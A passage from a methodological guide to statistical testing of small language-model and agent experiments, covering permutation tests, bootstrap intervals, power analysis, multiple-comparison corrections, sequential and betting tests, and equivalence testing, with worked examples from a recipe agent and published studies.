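- 5 pairs: 2 / 32 = 0.0625
- 6 pairs: 2 / 64 = 0.031
- 8 pairs: 2 / 256 = 0.008
- 10 pairs: 2 / 1,024 = 0.002, the case for the ten target features in the study by Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*

Ten runs arranged as five pairs can't reach a p-value of 0.05 with this test, but ten unpaired runs can reach 0.008. A paired experiment needs at least six pairs to reach 0.05.

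A permutation test should flip the signs of related tasks together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up software environments, sorts its tasks into 14 families that share a workspace and flips the sign of a whole family at once. This leaves 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns, few enough to check by computer. In its comparison of Gemini-3.6-Flash with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, 24 patterns were at least as extreme as the observed one, so p = 0.0015. The six recipe tasks fall into three reaction types, and flipping each type as a whole gives p = 2 / 8 = 0.25 instead of 0.031.

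### Why random permutations need an added one

Twenty runs per condition allow about 138 billion divisions. Researchers then draw a few thousand at random and count how many of them have a gap at least as large as the observed one. Call the number drawn m and the count b. The obvious estimate of the p-value is b / m, but it is slightly too low and can be zero. The correct formula is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

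If the signal has no effect, the observed gap and the m random gaps all come from the same distribution. Without ties, the observed gap is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (largest) to m + 1, so the chance that at most b random gaps exceed it is (b + 1) / (m + 1). An exact test doesn't need the added 1s, because the 252 divisions already include the observed one.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed how leaving out the added one raises the false positive rate. With 20 random permutations, a test at the 0.05 level rejects when b is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5 percent of the time. With 1,000 permutations the rate is 5.1 percent, which hardly matters for a single test. But if a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, and none has an effect, about 30 p-values will be exactly zero. Corrections for multiple testing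 can't remove them, because a p-value of zero stays zero when multiplied by any number.

Code for testing language models can have this problem too. One function in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) draws 500 permutations and returns b / m, so it returns zero in about 1 of every 501 tests in which nothing has changed.

Drawing more permutations can't lower the smallest p-value that the number of runs allows. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether a model represents personas separately from writing styles and topics. Each comparison had four items per group, and random relabelling gave p-values of 0.0149 for style and 0.0089 for topic. The paper points out that there are only 70 ways to divide eight items between two labelled groups of four, so a p-value below 1 / 70 = 0.014 reflects random sampling of those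 divisions rather than stronger evidence. The true limit is probably 2 / 70, because the paper's measure of overlap stays the same when the two groups swap labels. With so few divisions, it is better to use all of them than to sample at random.

### What ranks and resampling add

The rank-sum test, also known as the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney test, replaces each score with its rank in the combined list and then permutes the ranks. In the recipe data, the intact runs have ranks 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which sum to 36. Again, 22 of the 252 divisions are at least as extreme, so p = 0.087. The test also gives a simple description of the effect, which is that the intact score is higher than the altered one in 21 of the 25 pairings.

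Ranks help when a few scores are extreme. In the last section's example of a crash, the final altered run scored 0 instead of 58:

| Test | p-value with 58 | p-value with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's | 0.069 | 0.27 |
| Permutation of the mean gap | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| Exact rank-sum | 0.087 | 0.095 |

The crash barely affects either permutation method. The rank-sum test would give the same result for any final score below 58. But it tests whether scores tend to be higher in one condition, rather than whether the means differ. It also has the same smallest possible p-values as the permutation test, so ranking doesn't overcome the limit of having only three runs per condition.

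The bootstrap instead estimates a range for the size of an effect. Here it resamples the five scores in each condition separately, and the middle 95 percent of the resampled gaps form a confidence interval. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of language models playing strategic games, uses permutation tests for its p-values and the bootstrap for its intervals. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o's cooperation rose by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the players could exchange messages in natural language, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.21.

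With five runs, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. For the recipe data it extends from a little under 1 point to about 7, while Welch's interval was −0.4 to 8.4. The bootstrap interval therefore excludes zero, even though neither Welch's test nor the permutation test is significant. The bootstrap in effect divides the sum of squared deviations by five instead of four, which lowers the standard error from 1.84 to 1.65. It also ignores the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only five scores, which Welch's test accounts for.

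Resampling can't fix this because it only reuses the same five scores. No intact resample can contain a score above 68 or below 59, although a sixth run might well produce one. Taking a million resamples instead of 1,000 describes the five scores more precisely but adds no information about further runs.

### Comparing texts instead of scores

Sometimes the output is a text with no natural score, such as medical advice or the recipe agent's written plan for its next attempt. Rauba and colleagues use a permutation test for such cases. It has four steps:

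1. Sample k outputs from the original prompt and k from the altered one.
2. Convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Measure how similar two outputs are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way.
3. Collect the similarities between pairs of original outputs, called P₀, and those between each original output and each altered one, called P₁. Measure how far apart the two collections are. Rauba and colleagues mostly use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).
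4. Pool the 2k outputs, randomly choose k of them to play the part of the originals, and recalculate P₀, P₁ and the distance between them. Repeat this many times and calculate p with the added one.

If the alteration has no effect, an original output is about as similar to an altered output as to another original output, and P₀ and P₁ look alike. Step 4 reuses the texts from step 1, so it needs no further calls to the model.

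The test permutes the outputs, not the similarities, because only the outputs are exchangeable. With k = 5, ten texts produce 10 similarities in P₀ and 25 in P₁. One odd text among the originals affects four of the 10 and five of the 25. Shuffling the similarities would treat all 35 as independent, which is pseudoreplication. It would increase the number of possible divisions from 252 to more than 180 million and could produce a tiny p-value from ten texts.

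In one case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and other roles to change them. The table shows the distances for two of the models, with p-values where the difference was significant:

| Role | GPT-4 | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.41 (p < 0.01) |
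| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.24 (p < 0.05) |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.30 (p < 0.05) |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32 (p < 0.001) | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Reviewer for NeurIPS, an AI conference | 0.28 (p < 0.01) | 0.19 |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.14 |

GPT-4's results partly fit the expected pattern, while Gemma's nearly reverse it. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. The distances can't be interpreted without the permutation test, because small samples of similarities differ somewhat even when the prompt hasn't changed. GPT-4 had no detectable response to the instruction to act as a child, but it would be surprising if its answers had stayed the same.

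A non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift in the chosen similarity measure. In an appendix, Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with four embedding models. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with the model they used for most experiments, but all four did with each of the other three models, at p < 0.01 or lower. The medical roles probably did change the output distributions slightly, since almost any change to a prompt alters some token probabilities, so this test needs a baseline perturbation too.

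An embedding can also miss a difference that matters, such as a changed dose in otherwise identical advice. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Gao and colleagues that compares whole texts character by character or token by token. This test registers a changed dose, but also harmless rewording. If the services provide token probabilities, a test can compare those instead. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests a single token many times from each of two services and permutes the log-probabilities they return. This can reveal a change too small to alter the text, but only in the first token of the answer.

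## Deciding how many runs to make and when to stop

The ten recipe runs produced a 4-point gap that was not significant under either Welch's test or the permutation test. To interpret that result, a researcher needs to know the experiment's power, which is the probability that it would detect a real 4-point effect. Researchers should calculate power before the first run.

### From spread and number of runs to power

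Suppose each condition has n runs and the same true standard deviation σ. The gap between the two means then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If the researcher knew σ, a gap would be significant at the 0.05 level when it was at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gaps scatter around the true effect Δ, and 80 percent of them are larger than Δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80 percent power, Δ therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

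Δ = 2.80 × σ × √(2/n)

n = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

A significance level of 0.01 raises the 1.96 to 2.58, and a power of 90 percent raises the 0.84 to 1.28. Because Δ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, applies this formula to training seeds whose scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per recipe, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, but almost nobody runs a hundred seeds, according to the guide.

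The formula is too optimistic for small experiments, because the researcher has to estimate σ from the same few runs. That raises the threshold above 1.96 and makes it vary from one experiment to the next. The noncentral t-distribution accounts for both problems. It describes the values t takes when there is a true effect, and its shape depends on the degrees of freedom and on the size of the effect in standard errors, (Δ/σ) × √(n/2). Power is the share of this distribution that lies beyond the critical value t*. Statistical software can search for the effect that gives 80 percent:

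| Runs per condition | t* | Detectable effect, simple formula | Detectable effect, noncentral t | Recipe agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.29 σ | 3.07 σ | 9.0 points |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.77 σ | 2.02 σ | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.25 σ | 1.32 σ | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 2.02 | 0.89 σ | 0.91 σ | 2.7 points |

The last column uses a standard deviation of 2.92 points, the square root of the average of the two variances in the recipe data (12.5 and 4.5). The table is for Student's test. Welch's test needs slightly larger effects, about 6.1 points with five runs.

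The minimum detectable effect of the recipe experiment was therefore about 6 points. If the true effect is 4 points, five runs per condition give a significant result only 48 percent of the time, and the researcher needs ten per condition to reach 80 percent.

For designs that no table covers, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulating the experiment. The researcher assumes an effect and a spread, generates thousands of artificial data sets, runs the planned test on each one and counts how often it finds a significant effect in the right direction. The artificial data can include crashed runs, scores capped at a maximum or clustered tasks.

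### What a pilot can and cannot tell

The calculation requires a value for σ, and an estimate from five runs is imprecise. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate. For the five intact runs, the estimate is 3.54 points, so the interval is 2.1 to 10.2 points. Pooling both conditions narrows it to 2.0 to 5.6 points. Detecting a 4-point effect takes five runs per condition if σ is 2.0 points, but 32 if it is 5.6.

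Small pilots also tend to underestimate the standard deviation. Colas and colleagues found that estimates from five runs are 6 percent too low on average, and that an estimate 40 percent too low is not unusual. A researcher whose estimate was 40 percent too low would plan seven runs per condition instead of 17 to detect an effect of 0.9 standard deviations in a one-sided test. Seven runs would detect that effect a little under half the time.

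They advise using at least 20 pilot runs and then making more runs than the calculated number. Even with 20, the true standard deviation could be from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate, so the number of runs needed could be from about half to twice the number planned. Using scores from earlier work with the same agent on similar tasks is often the easiest way to improve the estimate.

Taking the effect size from the pilot is even riskier, because researchers usually follow up pilots that look promising, and chance is more likely to have enlarged the gap in those. The approach did succeed in a worked example by Colas and colleagues, where two versions of a reinforcement-learning algorithm differed by 1,382 points over five seeds each (p = 0.1). They calculated that ten seeds would be enough to detect a difference of that size, and with ten seeds the p-value was 0.0037.

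A better choice is the smallest effect that would matter. For someone deciding whether to pay for accurate yield measurements, that might be the smallest improvement that covers the cost of the measurements. Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn in *Beyond Power Calculations* that even this may be larger than the likely true effect, so it makes sense to calculate power for several effect sizes.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

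Calculating power from the observed gap after a non-significant result adds no information to the p-value, because both come from the same gap, standard error and degrees of freedom. In large samples, a p-value of 0.01 always corresponds to an "observed power" of 73 percent, 0.05 to 50 percent and 0.30 to 18 percent. The observed power for the recipe data is 48 percent, but this is not further evidence that the experiment was too small or that the effect is real.

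Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power of around 50% or less, whether or not there is an effect. Gelman and Carlin note that researchers often use observed power as an "alibi" for non-significant results. Card and colleagues advise against using it too.

Calculating power after an experiment is still useful if the effect size doesn't come from the observed gap between conditions. For example, with five runs per condition and a standard deviation of 2.92, the recipe experiment had a 16 percent chance of detecting a 2-point effect and a 97 percent chance of detecting an 8-point effect.

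### Why weak experiments exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that do turn out significant. With the spread in the recipe data, a gap has to be at least 4.4 points to be significant. If the true effect is 2 points, the experiment can only "find" it when chance has more than doubled it. Averaging over everything the experiment might produce, including samples with an unusually low spread, gives the following:

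| True effect | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Exaggeration | Significant gaps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 4.1 points | 4.1 times | 9% |
| 2 points | 16% | 4.5 points | 2.2 times | 1% |
| 4 points | 48% | 5.3 points | 1.3 times | Under 0.1% |

The average significant gap hardly depends on the true effect. A researcher who reports a significant gap of 4.5 points from this design can't tell from the gap alone whether the true effect of accurate yields is 4 points or 1.

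Gelman and Carlin call an exaggerated estimate a Type M (magnitude) error and an estimate in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. At 80 percent power, significant estimates average only 1.12 times the true effect, and almost none have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50 percent, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10 percent.

Even a sample of thousands can be too small to measure a small effect. A study of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). Research on births suggests that any true difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, 19 percent of significant results from such a study would point the wrong way, and significant results would overstate the size of the difference about eightfold on average.

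Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that Type S errors are incoherent because they only restate error rates that statisticians already use. To teach people about exaggeration, he prefers the critical effect size, which is the smallest gap that would be significant (4.4 points here). In a reply below the post, Gelman says he still recommends Type S and M calculations for designing studies, although he seldom needs them himself because he rarely selects results by significance. The disagreement doesn't affect the table. The critical effect size alone shows that this design will exaggerate any true effect smaller than about 4 points whenever the result is significant.

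### How much power published experiments have

Reinforcement-learning researchers ran into this problem before language-model researchers did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes training one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and splitting the results into two groups of five. The two groups differed significantly in a t-test across the whole of training (p = 0.0016). According to Colas and colleagues, every deep reinforcement-learning paper reviewed in the 2017 paper used five seeds or fewer.

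Card and colleagues then estimated the power of language experiments. On MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, a new model needed to beat the best existing one by 1.62 percentage points for the comparison to have 80 percent power. Papers claimed an average improvement of 0.63 points. Card and colleagues expected only 46 percent of the published comparisons they examined to have adequate power. Experiments with human raters also often lacked power. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, given the variation typical of most of the data sets they used.

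Recent safety evaluations can have even less statistical power because the behaviour they measure is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight sets of test prompts to detect a halving in harmful answers between an old model and a new one. If the old model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts, power ranges from 15 to 59 percent. HarmBench, one of the best-known sets, has 400 prompts and a power of 19 percent. A two-sided test with 80 percent power would need about 4,670 prompts per model. That calculation treats the two models' answers as independent, so a paired analysis of the same prompts might need fewer. A set too small for this comparison may still be large enough to show that one model's rate of harmful answers is low.

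Some researchers now plan for power. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how much reasoning scores vary, used 30 runs per configuration, a number justified by a power analysis. The standard deviation between runs had to be at most 0.021 for 90 percent power to detect a meaningful difference, but it was significantly higher in 22 combinations of model and benchmark.

The number of runs can also depend on the size of the test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public ranking of models, ran the 30 problems of AIME25 ten times and the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro once. Repeating the smaller test makes sense, but it doesn't increase the number of different problems tested.

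### Getting more power from the same budget

Adding runs always increases power, but slowly. Pairing runs can give the same power with fewer of them. Suppose the researcher gives the recipe agent the same starting ingredients once in each condition, and the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5. Seven pairs, or 14 runs, then give 80 percent power to detect a 4-point effect, which would take 20 unpaired runs.

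For tests made up of many questions, Miller gives a formula for the minimum detectable effect in a paired comparison of models A and B:

Δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n)

Each model answers each of n questions K times. ω² is the variance of the true difference between the models across questions, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between repeated answers to the same question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing K from 1 to 10 reduces the detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5, and no number of repeats could reduce it below 6.6.

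Ten answers to each of 198 questions come to 1,980 answers per model. By the same formula, about 610 questions answered once would do equally well. Adding new questions is therefore more efficient than repeating old ones when a researcher can get them, and repeats are useful when the set of questions is fixed.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these sources of variation across more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings. In paired comparisons, variation between repeated answers was typically larger than variation between questions, so averaging repeated answers often helped a great deal. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how much the two techniques gain together:

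| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

These figures are thresholds for significance. For 80 percent power, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large.

The intact and altered conditions can also use the same random numbers for sampling. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) finds that having two models generate tokens from a shared source of randomness can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them. For a one-word answer, the two conditions would then often differ only when the alteration had shifted the probabilities. The benefit probably disappears in long agent runs, where the choices soon diverge.

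A finer measure can also increase statistical power, as it did in the simulations by Yang and colleagues, and it needs no extra runs if the existing ones already recorded the data.

### Testing several signals

Suppose the researcher tests five features of the recipe agent's input at the 0.05 level. If none has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. A correction lowers the limit that each p-value has to meet:

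| Feature altered | p | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Ingredient prices | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Supplier names | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Dates | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Order of ingredients | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

With Bonferroni's method, only the yields pass. Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests remaining, so the limit rises from 0.05/5 to 0.05/4 and so on. It stops at the first failure, and here the yields and the prices pass. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent, and Holm's never finds fewer effects, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's except that it is easy to explain.

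The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and counts that result, and every result with a smaller p-value, as significant. Four of the five features pass. The method suits a first search through many signals, when a few false leads are acceptable. Holm's method is safer if a paper will claim that a model relies on one particular signal.

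All corrections for multiple comparisons reduce power. At the Bonferroni limit of 0.01, the recipe experiment's minimum detectable effect rises from 5.9 to 8.0 points, and the chance of detecting a 5.9-point effect falls from 80 percent to just under half. Restoring the 80 percent chance takes eight runs per condition instead of five. A permutation test with four runs per condition can't reach the 0.01 limit because its smallest possible p-value is 0.029. A researcher with a small budget therefore does better to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

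### Adding runs after looking at the result

Adding runs and testing again raises the chance of a false positive. Many researchers would do this after getting p = 0.069 with five runs per condition. If there is no effect and the researcher stops at the first p-value below 0.05, two equally spaced tests produce a false positive about 8 percent of the time, five tests about 14 percent, and ten tests about 19 percent. With no limit on the number of runs, a researcher would eventually find a significant result for any signal, even one the model doesn't use.

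*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that researchers justify their number of repetitions with a power analysis or by checking whether summary statistics stabilize as runs accumulate. The second method is reasonable when the aim is a precise estimate and the stopping rule depends only on precision, but it becomes optional stopping if the researcher is also watching the p-value.

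Group-sequential designs allow a fixed number of looks by making each one stricter. For five equally spaced looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5 percent, the two best-known sets of limits are:

| Look | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien-Fleming: stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

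Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early, but an experiment that continues to the end needs about 23 percent more runs than one with a single test at the same power. The O'Brien-Fleming limits add only about 3 percent because they leave the final test almost unchanged. Both sets of limits assume large samples, so they are approximate when there are only a few runs at each look.

The recipe researcher could have planned two looks at the data, after five and ten runs per condition. The O'Brien-Fleming limits are then 0.005 and 0.048. With a p-value of 0.069 at the first look, the researcher would continue to ten runs per condition, and a final p-value of 0.04 would count as significant. If the researcher chose this plan only after seeing the 0.069, the limits would no longer guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5%. A valid alternative would be to treat the runs already made as a pilot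 and analyse only a new set of runs.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

A betting test lets the researcher check the results after every run. In the design where the recipe agent does each task once with intact yields and once with altered ones, the researcher starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For each task, the researcher bets 60 percent of the current stake on the intact run scoring higher. A win multiplies the stake by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4. If the signal has no effect, each outcome has a probability of one half, so the expected multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 1. Because the game is then fair, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore stop and reject the null hypothesis whenever the stake reaches 20.

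If the intact run wins the first seven tasks, the stake reaches 1.6⁷ = 26.8 and the experiment can end there. If it wins ten of twelve, the stake finishes at 1.6¹⁰ × 0.4² = 17.6, which corresponds to a p-value of 1 / 17.6 = 0.057. An ordinary one-sided test of the same twelve results gives 0.019. The first p-value is larger because it allows for stopping at any time.

#### A betting test in practice

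Some betting tests also stay valid when the observations come from different distributions. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used one for this reason in a study of whether chance outcomes in an agent's runs affect its later decisions through the lessons it writes from those runs.

Each of 256 invented scenarios had two tools for a recurring task. One had succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of earlier runs and the other in 50 to 70 percent. In the main comparison, a scripted run used the better tool and either succeeded or failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the full record of both tools, the result of the scripted run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. As a control, other sessions read an irrelevant fact in place of the lesson.

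Across eleven models, sessions chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time after reading a lesson written from a chance failure, compared with 0.4 percent with the irrelevant fact. The main measure was how much more often sessions chose the worse tool after a failure than after a success, minus the same difference for the irrelevant fact. It was 11.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 9.7 to 12.6. The effect was 4.2 points in scenarios that stated that failures were independent and 18.1 points in scenarios that did not say whether they were. Without that statement, a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had developed a fault, so not every switch was clearly a mistake.

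Nakayashiki chose the analysis and published it with a timestamp before collecting the data. An effect counted only if it passed both a t-test and a betting test, each with Holm's correction for the two main comparisons. (The other comparison covered lucky successes of the worse tool, where lessons made almost no difference.) In simulations without any effect, the t-test alone had a false-positive rate of up to 10.6 percent when the scenarios had different expected values. Requiring both tests kept the rate at or below 0.6 percent.

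That protection reduced the test's power. For Claude Haiku 5.5, each scenario where the lesson shifted the choice in the predicted direction multiplied the stake by 1.375, each shift in the opposite direction multiplied it by 0.625, and the rest left it unchanged. Thirteen scenarios went the predicted way and one went the other way, so the final stake was 1.375¹³ × 0.625 = 39. This gave a p-value of 0.025, which Holm's correction doubled to 0.051, so the test did not detect the effect, although the t-interval for the same effect, 1.9 to 7.5 points, was clearly above zero. In the one contrary scenario, the model named one tool but gave a reason that favored the other. The betting test would have detected the effect if that one answer had been scored by its reason.

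Simulations run before the study showed that power depended on noise. For a single model, the procedure detected a true 10-point effect 97 percent of the time when 2 percent of answers differed by chance between conditions, but only 56 percent of the time when 10 percent did.

Nakayashiki ran the betting test once, on the complete data. The test's guarantee applies to the average over all 256 scenarios. It would not automatically hold if the test were stopped halfway, because the scenarios used by then might have larger expected effects than the rest. The results for individual models were exploratory and were not corrected for testing several models. Even with the strict rule, Nakayashiki puts the chance of at least one false detection among eleven unaffected models at about 6 percent.

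## Interpreting a result that is not significant

The ten recipe runs gave a gap of 4 points with a p-value of 0.069. An accurate summary would be "we did not detect an effect of shuffling the yields". Researchers often restate such a result as "the agent does not use its yields", which is a claim about the agent that these ten runs can't support.

The 95 percent confidence interval, −0.4 to 8.4 points, contains both zero and 8. The observed gap is exactly halfway between those two values, so the data fit an 8-point effect as well as they fit no effect. A test of the hypothesis that the true effect is 8 points would give p = 0.069, the same value as the test of zero effect. The p-value therefore does not show that the effect is zero.

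The experiment could also easily have missed a real effect, since its minimum detectable effect was about 6 points.

### Two published examples

*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) describes an agent that learns to solve grid-world puzzles by trial and error and stores advice from a language model in its memory. The paper compares it with LLM4Teach, an earlier method that queries a language model much more often. On one puzzle, MIRA made about 30 queries and LLM4Teach made more than 500. If the two methods perform equally well, MIRA is clearly the better choice.

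Nourzad and Joe-Wong ran eight Welch's tests, comparing average return (the reward collected per attempt) and success rate on four puzzles. None was significant, and they take this to suggest that MIRA "performs comparably to LLM4Teach across all reported metrics". The published t values imply only three seeds per method. Five of the eight comparisons show how much the intervals vary:

| Puzzle and measure | LLM4Teach | MIRA | p | 95% interval for the difference |
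|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, return | 0.912 | 0.898 | 0.85 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
| LavaCrossing, return | 0.884 | 0.855 | 0.78 | −0.24 to 0.30 |
| RedBlueDoor, return | 0.901 | 0.911 | 0.89 | −0.19 to 0.17 |
| RedBlueDoor, success rate | 0.956 | 0.944 | 0.41 | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| RedBall, success rate | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.94 | −0.07 to 0.08 |

In LavaCrossing, LLM4Teach's true average return could be 0.30 higher than MIRA's, a difference of about a third of MIRA's score. The success rates in RedBlueDoor are the best evidence that the methods are similar, because their interval is the narrowest of the eight, yet that comparison has the lowest p-value. A high p-value is therefore a poor guide to how similar two methods are.

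The paper also says that MIRA consistently outperforms a hierarchical reinforcement-learning baseline. If the baseline had three seeds too, Welch's test finds no significant difference between its average return and MIRA's on any of the four puzzles. The reasoning that makes MIRA comparable to LLM4Teach would make the baseline comparable to MIRA. (The claim that MIRA learns faster than the baseline rests on separate training curves.)

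Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked a question about reliance. Their agent spent six rounds editing the signup pages of a website, and a simulator counted how many users would sign up. An automatic gate kept each change only if the count rose. In one condition, the agent then read the new count and how much it had changed. In the other, it read only whether the gate had accepted its change. Each condition had three runs:

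| Feedback | Final signups | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and numbers | 130, 117, 92 | 113 |
| Verdict only | 122, 104, 104 | 110 |

Park and Choi found that an agent whose own claims decided which changes to keep finished with an average of only 76.7 signups. Since removing the numbers made little difference, they conclude that the reason the gate did better is "not the information content of the feedback but what the gate is grounded in".

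Welch's 95 percent interval for the benefit of seeing the numbers runs from about −37 to 43 signups. The advantage Park and Choi were trying to explain was 36 signups, so the numbers could account for all of it or none of it. They add that, with three repetitions, they do not claim that the information has no effect. That caveat is correct, but it contradicts the conclusion they have just drawn. Their data suggest that an agent can do well without the numbers, since the verdict-only runs all ended with more than 100 signups. Whether the numbers would help it do better is still unknown.

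### Testing whether an effect is negligible

The usual equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). It starts with an equivalence margin, δ, the largest difference that would still count as negligible. The null hypothesis is that the effect is too large to ignore, rather than that it is zero, so a significant result is evidence that the effect is negligible.

An effect can be too large in either direction, so there are two hypotheses to reject. One is that the true effect is −δ or lower, and the other is that it is δ or higher. With d as the observed gap and SE as its standard error, the test statistics are:

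t₁ = (d + δ) / SE

t₂ = (δ − d) / SE

Suppose the recipe researcher set a margin of 5 points before making the ten runs. The observed gap is 4 points and its standard error is 1.84, so

t₁ = (4 + 5) / 1.84 = 4.88, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.001

t₂ = (5 − 4) / 1.84 = 0.54, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.30

The first test rules out a drop of 5 points or more from accurate yields, but the second does not rule out a benefit of 5 points or more. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two, 0.30, so the researcher can't call the effect negligible. The researcher doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because a claim of equivalence requires both to succeed.

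A 90 percent confidence interval gives the same answer more simply. The effect is equivalent to zero at the 0.05 level if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90 percent instead of 95 because each one-sided test allows a 5 percent error at its own end. For the recipe data, it is

4 ± 1.92 × 1.84, or about 0.5 to 7.5 points

This interval extends beyond 5, so the ten runs don't show equivalence. They don't show a difference either. Although this interval excludes zero, the usual two-sided test at the 0.05 level corresponds to the 95 percent interval, which includes zero.

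Failing an equivalence test is no more informative than failing to find a difference. The test would also have failed if the 90 percent interval had been −6 to 6, but that interval would not be evidence that the yields matter.

When researchers treat non-significance as proof of no effect, they have an incentive to run small, noisy experiments. TOST removes this incentive because noise widens the interval and makes equivalence harder to show. Equivalence can still be too easy to show if researchers count dependent observations as independent, which makes the interval too narrow, or if a broken experiment shrinks the effect itself. For example, if a software error gave the agent the correct yields in both conditions, enough runs would show equivalence, so a claim of equivalence needs a positive control.

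### Choosing the margin

Whoever will use the result should set the margin, because it depends on what they will use the result for. If accurate yield measurements are worth their cost only when they raise the score by at least 5 points, 5 points is a sensible margin for the person paying for them. Someone studying how agents learn might care about an effect of 1 point. A hospital checking whether a patient's gender affects a model's advice might set an even smaller margin, because a small shift can affect many patients.

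If no obvious practical consequence sets the margin below which an effect is negligible, a researcher can base the margin on a familiar effect. This could be the change in score caused by a baseline perturbation, such as presenting the yields as a table, or a fraction of the positive control's effect. A margin stated in standard deviations is riskier, because noisier scores then allow a larger effect to count as negligible.

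Anyone who benefits from a claim of equivalence has a reason to choose a wide margin, which makes the claim easier to support. A company that wants to show that its model ignores gender, for example, should publish the margin and the reasons for it before collecting data, and preferably let someone else set it.

The number of runs depends on both the margin and the true effect. With a standard deviation of 2.92 points, as in the recipe data, an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence takes approximately the following:

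| Margin | True effect | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 7 |
| 5 points | 2 points | 13 |
| 5 points | 4 points | 106 |
| 2.5 points | 0 | 24 |
| 1 point | 0 | 147 |

The number of runs in the first row is about the same as the number needed to detect a 5-point difference, so showing equivalence doesn't always take more runs. It takes many runs when the margin is small or the true effect is close to the margin. A researcher who assumes that the true effect is exactly zero will often plan too few runs.

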